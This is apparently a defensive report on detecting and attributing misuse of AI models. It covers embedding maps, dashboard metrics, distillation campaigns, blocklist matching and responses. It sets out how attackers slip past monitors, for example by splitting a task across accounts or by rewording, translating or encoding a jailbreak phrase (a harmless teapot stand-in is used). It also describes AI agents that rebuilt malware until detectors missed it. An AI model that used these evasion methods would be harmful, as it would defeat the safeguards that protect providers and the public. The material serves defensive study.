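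Suppose prompts in the same group are a distance of 1 apart and prompts in different groups are 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to each gives 100 and 108, which are distances of 10 and about 10.4. Prompts in different groups are now only 4% farther apart than prompts in the same group, instead of three times as far, yet t-SNE draws the same two clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that any map with clear clusters could also have come from data with almost no clusters.

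Small changes in the data can greatly change the map. When Bergam and colleagues took 200 equally spaced points and changed the squared distances by about 1%, both t-SNE and UMAP produced very different maps. In another test, t-SNE correctly showed 400 points as two clusters, but adding one point in the middle destroyed this pattern. A single planted point affected UMAP less, but several could still change its clusters. An attacker might be able to plant prompts that have this effect, although the researchers did not test this on live traffic.

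The user's settings also matter, especially the number of neighbours the method tries to preserve. De Bodt and colleagues compare adjusting the settings to focusing a microscope, and recommend trying several values and more than one method. If a cluster appears at only one setting, the analyst should question whether it is real before suspecting the accounts in it.

The most relevant test for rare attacks is by Bergam and colleagues, who mapped 5,050 financial records, of which 50 (about 1%) were fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones. Principal component analysis, an older method that plots data along the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the fraudulent records apart. Bergam and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers, whereas Jeon and colleagues list outlier detection among the tasks that suit it. The fraud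 test is closer to an analyst's problem, and attacks may make up far less than 1% of real traffic.

Rare attacks can also disappear from the map because the software draws thousands of harmless points on top of them. Drawing the largest groups first fixes this. Colouring the points by something that wasn't used to make the map, such as the sign-up date, can reveal groups that the text alone doesn't.

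De Bodt and colleagues advise against running further calculations on a flat map, and say any pattern found there needs an independent test. JailbreakHunter's success rates and Hodoscope's colours both come from areas of a flat map. Both are useful for choosing what to read next. Zhong and colleagues describe Hodoscope's colours as a visual guide, not a statistical test.

### When the count of blocked requests improves

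Many dashboards put the number of blocked requests at the top. That number depends on how many attacks arrive and how many the defence recognises, so it can fall because attackers gave up or because they found attacks that the defence misses.

Brown and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that split a task within one conversation, but only 20% of those that spread it over separate accounts. As an invented example, suppose attackers switch from ordinary attacks to distributed ones between January and February. The monitor blocks 95% of ordinary attacks and 20% of distributed ones, and every attack it misses succeeds.

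| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 1,000 | 500 |
| Distributed attacks | 0 | 500 |
| Blocked | 950 | 575 |
| Succeeded | 50 | 425 |

Successful attacks have risen more than eightfold, but the dashboard shows 39% fewer blocked attacks, which a manager could easily mistake for good news. A rise in blocked attacks is no more reliable as a measure, because one person who fails 500 times before succeeding adds 500 to the count.

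Counting successes by moderation flags, as JailbreakHunter does, has a similar flaw. If the moderation tool gets worse at recognising harmful answers, the displayed success rate falls.

Reading a random sample of allowed requests is unlikely to reveal missed attacks when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing any. A better check is for staff to send, say, 100 known attacks of different kinds through the system each week and display the share caught for each kind. This measures recall only against attacks the staff know about, but it would have exposed February's problem.

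### Correcting a wrong first reading

Ten days after the provider suspended the 40 chess accounts, the analyst opens the map and sees a large new patch beside the old template. It contains 310 accounts, all asking for explanations of chess moves. A small patch of 15 accounts is far away, among children's stories. She concludes that the operator has returned with nearly eight times as many accounts, and drafts an order to suspend all 310. Before sending it, she checks the other displays.

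| | Large patch | Small patch |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Beside the old template | Among children's stories |
| Timeline | Begins on a Saturday morning and stops each night | Begins two days after the suspensions and runs evenly day and night |
| Account graph | 298 payment cards, one shared network address | Three payment cards, two network addresses that suspended accounts had used |

All 310 accounts form one star in the graph because they share the address of a conference centre that is hosting a junior chess tournament. The star at first seems to confirm her suspicion, but the accounts use almost as many payment cards as there are accounts, and when she colours the graph by sign-up date, she sees that the dates are spread over two years.

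She opens a few sessions from the small patch. Every bedtime story contains a complete explanation of a chess position, told by a knight. In the full embeddings, these prompts have an average similarity of 0.78 to the surrounding children's stories and 0.70 to the old template. Ordinary children's stories score about 0.30 against that template. The prompts resemble two distant groups, but the flat map could place them beside only one. She cancels the order against the 310 accounts and opens a case on the 15.

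## Attributing a campaign to an operator

The analyst can suspend the 15 storytelling accounts once she is confident that the chess operator runs them too. She would need different and better evidence to say which company that operator is.

### Four claims about who is responsible

Analysts use the word attribution for several claims of rising difficulty. The table applies them to the chess campaign.

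| Claim | Chess example | Supporting evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same technique | Both groups of accounts extract chess explanations | Similar prompts, the same client software | Strangers copied a public prompt |
| Same operator | Whoever ran the 40 accounts runs the 15 | Shared cards and addresses, coordinated timing | Both groups bought access from one proxy network |
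| Type of actor | A European software company | Language, working hours, the use it could make of the answers | The operator imitates somebody else's habits |
| Named person or organisation | One particular start-up | Names in request metadata, company records, a matching product launch | Somebody planted the name |

The political scientists Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide the work similarly in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015). Investigators ask how an attack worked, then what kind of operation it belonged to, and finally who was responsible and why. They can answer much of the first question from technical traces, but the last also requires knowledge of motives and politics. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree that depends on the attacker's mistakes and the investigators' time and skill. The analyst followed this approach when she recorded high confidence that one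 operator ran the 40 accounts and low confidence that the operator was the start-up.

The value of a clue depends on how often it would turn up if the claim were false:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if the claim is true ÷ chance of the clue if it is false)

Suppose the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the chess operator runs the 15 accounts. She sees that they use two of the old network addresses, and guesses that the same operator would reuse an address half the time. If the addresses belong to a private rented server, an unrelated group might appear there one time in a thousand. The clue multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500, so they become 500 to 3, a probability of 99.4%. If the addresses belong to a popular VPN, a service that hides its customers behind its own addresses, an unrelated group might appear there one time in five. The clue multiplies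 the odds by only 2.5, and the probability is 45%. The second VPN address adds almost nothing to the first, because any customer of that service is likely to use both.

### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Payment records link accounts well, but they can point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes proxy networks that resell Claude, pay with fake or stolen cards, and also use stolen access keys. In one case, extortionists used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's billing record would have led an investigator to the victim of the theft.

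The hours when a campaign is active can suggest the operator's time zone, and a gap during a national holiday can suggest a country. Automation removes both clues. In September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. Its warning signs include constant use without idle periods, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Such traffic is easier to flag as automated but gives less evidence of the operator's location.

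Request metadata, the information sent with a prompt, can be much more revealing. For example, a coding tool might send a file path that includes the user's name. Operators can remove such details, and Help Net Security reports that distillers do. The advisory itself, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published as *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also describes third-party aggregators that automatically obscure user metadata.

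Reused code and prompts show a common source, which may be a public forum or even a language model. Two operators in Clark's data sent identical client names, probably because each had asked a coding assistant for the same thing.

A provider also has the operator's working notes, because the operator typed them into the model as prompts. Investigators of ordinary hacking seldom get such notes. But the person who wrote a prompt may not control the account that sent it. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. The account was a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and its operator logged in through proxies shared with a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Those logins tied the account to the network but did not show who had written the application.

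Outside records, such as domain registrations and staff profiles, are useful because the operator of a campaign usually can't edit them later. However, anyone who wants to frame a company can read its staff page and put an engineer's name into a request. A planted clue is most likely to mislead investigators when they have no other clue of that kind. To mislead a wider investigation, the forger would also have to match the target's payments, infrastructure and product plans.

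### Anthropic's February 2026 case

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had generated more than 16 million prompt-answer pairs. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a named company with high confidence.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
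| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product roadmap |

Anthropic also cited matching network addresses and, in some of the cases, industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Most of Anthropic's evidence about the DeepSeek accounts shows that they worked together. A reseller's accounts might also share payment methods and spread requests evenly, so the attribution to DeepSeek rests mainly on the metadata. Anthropic did not say which fields matched for Moonshot, and the strength of that attribution depends on them. A staff member's unpublished work address would be much stronger evidence than a common surname.

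The roadmap is weaker evidence on its own, since many AI companies were trying to improve their models' coding at the time. But Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could compare the traffic with the later launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, the operator redirected nearly half of the traffic to it within 24 hours. This is better evidence of the operator's purpose than of its identity, since any attentive distiller would have wanted the newer model.

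Anthropic published no addresses, payment records or samples of metadata, and it did not identify the partners. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, who could check at least some of the work. There are good reasons to withhold such details, because the records contain personal data and an operator that learned which field identified it would remove that field. Rid and Buchanan argue that investigators tend to overrate the risks of disclosure, and that publishing more detail makes an accusation more credible and lets outsiders correct it.

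In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects questioned the emphasis of Anthropic's announcement more than its attribution. Lambert pointed out that the announcement named DeepSeek first although DeepSeek's use was quite small, at about 1% of the exchanges. Lambert also noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed whether the requests came through its API, its chat app or its coding tool. Another newsletter, Latent Space, pointed out that it is hard to tell from API traffic whether someone intends to train a model. Even a correctly identified company may only have been evaluating the model.

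### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's September report attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies, again with high confidence, and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average for each.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
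| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators in June. The letter cited 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. For both totals to be right, the campaign must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. That is plausible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The numbers of accounts are harder to compare, because in September Anthropic described two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 accounts,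 without explaining how they relate to the earlier 25,000.

Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Identical wording in every request is strong evidence that the requests came from one system. The fixed prompt would also have helped Anthropic count Alibaba's requests. Some accounts in the second pool sent requests for its rivals DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, so counting everything from those accounts would have attributed the rivals' requests to Alibaba.

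The prompt doesn't identify Alibaba, though, and Anthropic presents it as part of the method, not as evidence for naming the company. A better clue may be that the operators also used Claude to develop Alibaba's internal infrastructure for building models. That work could have exposed internal code and file names, but Anthropic doesn't say it identified the company this way.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, and real people had written them, so each would have looked like an ordinary customer's account by volume or wording. Khilar's simulations did not include relayed traffic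 of this kind.

Moonshot also saved some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's hidden reasoning from them to train its models. It took coded references to that reasoning from one session and presented them in another. A provider can record which account receives each reference and link that account to any other that later presents it. Anthropic does not say whether it used this evidence.

Relays also make it easy to misidentify who operates an account. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice, and the requests DeepSeek passed on included some from an IT operator who was handling data from a Russian defence agency. An analyst who read only those prompts could have attributed the account to the Russian government.

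In two other cases, the company that trained a model may not have sent the requests. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. Anthropic points out that the service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. This fits with the service existing to collect training data, but a reseller might also offer only the models its customers can't buy elsewhere in China. Anthropic does not disclose how it connected the shell company to MiniMax.

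For the distillation cases in general, the September report describes methods and volumes at length but lists no domains, addresses or other indicators. In the same report's account of a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic published the operator's domains, a proxy address and the names of ten apps so that outsiders could look for themselves, but called the operator only "a China-based app studio".

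### Replies from the companies and governments

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond either. Silence is weak evidence for or against a company's involvement, since lawyers often advise it.

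China's Commerce Ministry responded to the wider accusations but did not address particular accounts or records. Its statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, said that the US claims "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, told China's state-run *Global Times* that the claim against Alibaba reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance. He also stressed that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian's points concern Anthropic's motives and the legitimacy of distillation, not whether the accounts belonged to Alibaba.

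Anthropic's motives matter when outsiders cannot check its evidence. It competes with the companies it names, and in the June letter it asked Congress to penalise them and to close loopholes that give them access to American chips.

The US government has backed the accusations and become more specific over time. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April accused foreign actors in general terms. By September, the NSA, CISA and FBI had issued an advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they did not claim that it ordered them. Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) reported that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations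 a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. The six companies did not immediately respond.

The advisory is only partial corroboration. It covers GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, so it probably draws on more than Anthropic's records. But its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models copied and the skills sought without explaining how the agencies traced the requests. At least one entry also gets dates wrong. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

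### How far other investigators go

In its threat report of February 2026, Google attributed frequent attempts to distil its Gemini models to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any of them. Anthropic named three operators the same month. The difference could lie in the evidence or in policy, and outsiders can't tell which. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini, so the group may be able to compare an operator's traces on several platforms.

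OpenAI identified the operators' country of origin in a case it published in August 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) describes a group that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operators told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their Russian origin. This would have hidden their origin from readers of the posts, but OpenAI could see the instruction. One user also kept asking for Russian summaries of a Telegram channel called "American Observer". OpenAI judged that the campaign was distinct from known Russia-linked operations. The language clues are evidence of where the operators came from, but they don't show who directed them, because both state agencies and private contractors run influence campaigns.

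The alias was the end point for Pillar Security, which investigated the resale operation Bizarre Bazaar. Its decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. According to Techzine, one set of machines scanned for exposed AI servers, a second tested whether they worked, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold the access at discounts of 40–60%. Pillar traced the operation to somebody who uses the name "Hecker", on the following evidence:

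- The marketplace's control panel greeted visitors with "Hiii I'm Hecker".
- The marketplace shared infrastructure with another website, nexeonai.com, which others had publicly accused of attacking its competitors.
- Both sites used the same Cloudflare nameservers, which direct visitors to a site, and the same DMARC records, which tell mail servers how to handle forged email.

The greeting would be easy to plant, but a seller has a reason to display a brand that customers recognise. Shared nameservers are weak evidence because Cloudflare assigns the same ones to many customers. Matching DMARC records are stronger evidence if they send reports to the same private mailbox than if they use a standard template. Together, these clues are fair evidence that one person or group ran both sites, but they don't reveal the operator's legal name.

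Pillar also separated a second campaign from Bizarre Bazaar. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic was aimed at finding servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. Because this aim was different, Pillar judged that a different actor was responsible. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, as one group can have two aims.

Microsoft identified members of a group it calls Storm-2139. It uses the "Storm" prefix for groups whose identity it has not yet established. Members collected exposed customer keys for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, altered what the models would do and resold access, which buyers used to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft reports in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network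 abusing generative AI* (2025) that members then speculated online about one another's identities, and that some wrote to its lawyers to blame others. In February 2025, it named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the identities of two more in the United States to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations.

The lawsuit produced evidence that request logs could not provide. Accusations by suspects who want to shift the blame need checking, but the accused can contest them in court.

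### Why skill is a poor clue to identity

Investigators have long treated an attack's sophistication as a sign of a well-funded team, and often of a government. Language models weaken that inference because anyone can use them to carry out attacks beyond their own skill. Anthropic says in its September report that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. Its examples are a political activist with stolen keys, criminals working for money and a state espionage operator, each of whom attacked several victims in ways that would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

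Anthropic's larger body of evidence comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue distinguishes tactics, which are aims such as stealing data, from techniques, which are ways to achieve them. They found 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. They selected accounts with enough detail to map, so the figures don't describe everyone Anthropic banned.

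Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network).

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation there. The number of techniques an actor used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

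The study measured risk and did not test whether analysts could identify the actors. Still, if beginners use nearly as many techniques as experts, an analyst who sees 18 techniques can't conclude much about who is using them. Lateral movement was a better marker of high risk, but it may also become less useful. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, as more actors used Claude inside networks they had already broken into. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

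Every action fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent choosing its next step by itself or carrying out a whole sequence without a person. The clearest example is the espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code to run much of the intrusion. The operation got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk actors had used more. Two campaigns with matching ATT&CK profiles may therefore have little in common. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

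AI help also makes reused code less useful for attribution. Anthropic's September report describes Russian-speaking spies whose AI agents checked whether security products detected their malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Investigators who link attacks through distinctive code fragments would have fewer stable ones to compare.

Anthropic attributed that campaign by other means, citing an operator's language and online handle, the group's methods, and its targets, which included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a known hacking group. The US government has separately linked Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. A claim that the SVR misused Claude depends on both links, so it can be no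 more certain than the weaker one.

Automation makes up for an operator's lack of skill better than it makes up for careless habits. A French-speaking extortionist in the same report ran a large automated system for harvesting passwords and keys, but uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network and exposed the address of one of the system's servers.

### When a name is needed

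To block a campaign, a provider mostly needs to know which accounts belong together. If 40 accounts share six payment cards and one prompt template, suspending them stops the same traffic whether the operator is a start-up or a student. Waiting to identify the operator would only give them more time to collect answers.

A provider can enforce some rules if it knows a general fact about the actor, such as their location. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in May 2026 it banned the accounts behind two research projects on toxins for breaking its rules on supported regions. It had to show only that the researchers were in an unsupported region, not that they meant harm. Its biological safety classifier had let most of their work through by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these projects dealt with new compounds.

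Anthropic nevertheless tries to attribute proxy traffic to a specific organisation before it acts, so that it can act against everything the organisation runs. This makes sense when an operator has several pools of accounts, since the first pool alone would make the operator look smaller than it is. But if Anthropic named the wrong organisation, its response would harm subsidiaries and employees who had no part in the campaign.

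Lawsuits and sanctions require a person or organisation that can be held responsible for the conduct. Microsoft's case shows that an American court can act against websites before the defendants are identified, but a plaintiff can't collect damages from an alias. Even strong evidence of who the operator is may not lead to a remedy. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API does not count as exporting it, so the existing controls don't cover distillation.

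Diplomatic accusations require the most evidence, because the accuser has to persuade other governments and may also have to show that a state directed a company, which traffic logs are unlikely to reveal.

In the chess case, the two shared addresses belong to a rented server with a single customer. The analyst suspends the 15 accounts and passes their three payment cards to the colleague who maintains the blocklist. She leaves the start-up's name in her notes, marked as low confidence, and nobody writes to its lawyers.

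## What a blocklist contains and how it matches

The colleague who receives the three payment cards has to turn them into blocklist entries. Each entry needs a value to look for, a rule for comparing it with new traffic, and an action to take when it matches. The rule depends mainly on whether the value is something the attacker wrote, a sign of who the attacker is, or a place the requests came from.

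| Type of entry | Examples | Matching rule | Typical speed | How an attacker replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Phrases, patterns, embeddings of known attacks | Text search or similarity threshold | Microseconds for a phrase, milliseconds for an embedding | Rewords the prompt |
| Identity | Accounts, access keys, cards, devices | Exact lookup | Microseconds | Opens an account or finds another card |
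| Infrastructure | Addresses, networks, domains | Exact lookup or a range | Microseconds | Switches VPN server or rents a new machine |

### Phrases, patterns and embeddings

The simplest content entry is a phrase. The software typically converts the prompt to lower case, strips the punctuation and searches for the phrase. The Aho–Corasick algorithm can search for thousands of phrases in one pass through the prompt, so a longer list hardly slows it down. Matching only whole words avoids some obvious false matches. In *Denied words*, a help page for the chatbot platform Ingenious, the entry "crypto" matches "crypto!" but not "cryptography".

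A pattern, usually a regular expression, describes a family of texts, such as those with one word followed closely by another. It can match text with small edits, but somebody has to anticipate those edits. Patterns also tend to run more slowly than phrase searches. In some software, a badly written pattern can take so long on certain prompts that the filter delays the service.

An embedding entry stores the embedding of a known attack and matches any prompt whose similarity to it is above a threshold. Defenders don't have to predict how an attacker will edit the prompt, but the comparison takes more computation than matching text directly and also matches legitimate prompts with similar meanings.

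Suppose a provider adds the phrase "speak as the lidless teapot" to its blocklist, as a harmless stand-in for the opening of a jailbreak. The pattern matches "speak", followed by up to three other words, then "lidless teapot". Attackers send the first four messages in the table, and a teacher sends the last. The similarity scores are invented.

| Message | Similarity | Exact phrase | Pattern | Embedding above 0.80 | Embedding above 0.87 |
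|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak as the lidless teapot. | 1.00 | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Speak only as a lidless teapot. | 0.95 | Missed | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Talk like a teapot that has lost its lid. | 0.88 | Missed | Missed | Hit | Hit |
| Parle comme la théière sans couvercle. | 0.83 | Missed | Missed | Hit | Missed |
| Why do my pupils keep typing "speak as the lidless teapot"? | 0.86 | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Correctly ignored |
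| **Attacks caught** | | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| **Harmless messages flagged** | | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

No threshold classifies all five correctly, because the teacher's question is closer to the listed phrase than the French translation is. The translation scores as high as 0.83 only if the embedding model places different languages in the same space, and a model trained on English alone might miss it. Requiring the whole prompt to equal the phrase would let the teacher's question through, but an attacker could get past the entry by adding one word.

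*Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 272 studies and sorts the ways attackers modify a prompt. Its categories include synonyms, translation and encoding, which rewrites the text in a cipher or code. Encoded text might escape every test in the table unless the software decodes it first.

### Limits of two cloud products

Deployers can often get a content blocklist from the cloud company that hosts their model. Microsoft offers one in Foundry, its service for running models, and AWS offers one in Bedrock.

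| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of entries | 10,000 per list | 10,000 |
| Maximum length of an entry | 1,000 characters | 100 characters, and three words in the web console |
| Matching rule | Exact match or regular expression | Exact match |

AWS documents the three-word limit in *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, the character limit in *GuardrailWordConfig* and the maximum number of entries in *GuardrailWordPolicy*.

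The teapot phrase has five words, so it is short enough for Foundry but too long for Bedrock's console. A deployer on Bedrock might shorten it to "lidless teapot", but the entry would then also match a potter's question about a lidless teapot. Bedrock lets the deployer set an entry to report matches without blocking them. Running a new entry this way for a week would show which users it would have blocked.

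Microsoft's second product, Azure AI Content Safety, allows up to 10,000 entries across all of a customer's lists and up to 128 characters per entry, so a deployer can't simply copy a large Foundry list into it. A new entry takes effect after about five minutes in either Microsoft product. All of these lists hold only text, so a deployer has to block cards and addresses somewhere else.

### Accounts, cards and devices

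The software matches an identity entry by looking up an exact code in an index, which takes about as long with a million entries as with ten. An attacker can't evade the entry by rewording a prompt, because the entry blocks everything a listed account sends. Listing a card does more against a campaign than listing an account, because it also blocks accounts the operator hasn't opened yet. If somebody signs up with one of the three cards from the chess case, the provider can refuse the account before the first prompt arrives.

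Device entries are less exact. The provider computes a device's fingerprint from details such as its browser version, screen size and fonts. A browser update can change a device's fingerprint, and two identical library computers may have the same one.

An attacker may need only an email address to open a new account, though a provider can make this harder by demanding a phone number or a document. Payment cards take more effort to replace, but criminals can buy stolen ones. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory that lists groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details as one sign of distillation. This suggests that even well-organised operators have trouble varying these details across thousands of accounts.

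### Addresses, networks and domains

An infrastructure entry can cover a single IP address or a range. The entry 203.0.113.0/24, for example, covers all 256 addresses that start with 203.0.113. Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, one home connection commonly gets 2⁶⁴ addresses, so defenders have to list the whole block. A domain entry usually covers subdomains too. It can stop sign-ups from a suspicious email domain, or stop a model's tools from visiting a website named in a prompt injection.

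Address entries can be very effective for a short time. The two addresses behind most of GreyNoise's decoy sessions already had a history of attacks, so a company with a general list of hostile addresses might have blocked them on the first day. But their burst lasted only eleven days. After that, the entries would have blocked little attack traffic, and they might have blocked the next people to rent the addresses.

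### The Pyramid of Pain

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. He was responding to a report on a hacking group by the security company Mandiant. Defenders had seized on the report's long list of domain names, but Bianco saw little discussion of its data on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. The last column of the table gives rough equivalents for attacks on language models.

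| Level, cheapest first | What the attacker must do | Rough equivalent for language models |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Change one bit of the file | The hash of an exact prompt |
| Addresses | Switch to another, at almost no cost | The same |
| Domains | Register, pay for and host a new one | Sign-up email domains |
| Artifacts | Find out what gave the tool away and fix it | Client names, prompt templates |
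| Tools | Find or build a replacement, and learn it | A working jailbreak, software that spreads requests across accounts |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way to work | Splitting a task across accounts |

In one of Bianco's examples, an attacker's scanner identifies itself by a name with an extra space. The name is easy to correct, but the attacker first has to work out that it caused the block. Similarly, one entry for the software fingerprint that GreyNoise found across 62 addresses would have blocked nearly as much traffic as 62 address entries, and would have kept working after the senders changed addresses.

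Bianco places fuzzy hashes, which tolerate small changes to a file, at the tools level rather than with ordinary hashes. By the same reasoning, an embedding entry ranks above an exact phrase, because replacing words with synonyms isn't enough to evade it. The pyramid has no level for payment cards or identity documents, which matter much more to a provider with paying customers than to a company defending its own network.

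The ranking also assumes that people replace detected items by hand. The Russian-speaking spies whose AI agents rebuilt detected malware also automated the choice and registration of domains. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get round a detection faster than defenders can develop and deploy one. If so, the middle of the pyramid has become easier to replace. The top probably remains harder to replace, because a distiller who wants millions of answers has to send millions of requests, whether a person or an AI writes the software.

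### Responses to a match

A match doesn't have to lead to a refusal.

| Response | What the sender notices | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | An error or a refusal | A phrase with few honest uses |
| Slow the account down | Longer waits or a lower limit | Possible bulk copying |
| Answer with a weaker model | Possibly nothing | Probable distillation |
| Demand an identity check | A request for a document or phone number | A card or device linked to a banned account |
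| Send for review | Nothing until staff act | Ambiguous content, such as the teacher's question |
| Ban the account | Loss of access | A confirmed campaign |

Several weak matches can justify a review when one wouldn't. Detection.FYI's *Unusual High Word Policy Blocks Detected* is a monitoring rule for accounts that repeatedly trigger Bedrock's word filter. Under this rule, the analyst should look for other alerts on the account in the past 48 hours and read its prompts and answers from the past 24. The analyst should also check whether the activity occurred when a human user would normally be awake, and whether the account belongs to someone testing a new model or policy. During the investigation, the company can limit or disable the account.

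The most contentious response is to secretly weaken the answers given to suspected distillers, as the joint advisory recommends. According to SecureWorld, a provider could make the model's reasoning less deep, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew would find a way around the measure. The agencies make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, who should be told about any change.

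SecureWorld objects that a large customer or a benchmarking team can look much like a distiller, and that heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. This is a serious problem because a customer can complain about a refusal, but a benchmarking team that unknowingly gets weaker answers would publish the wrong scores.

### Source, confidence and expiry date

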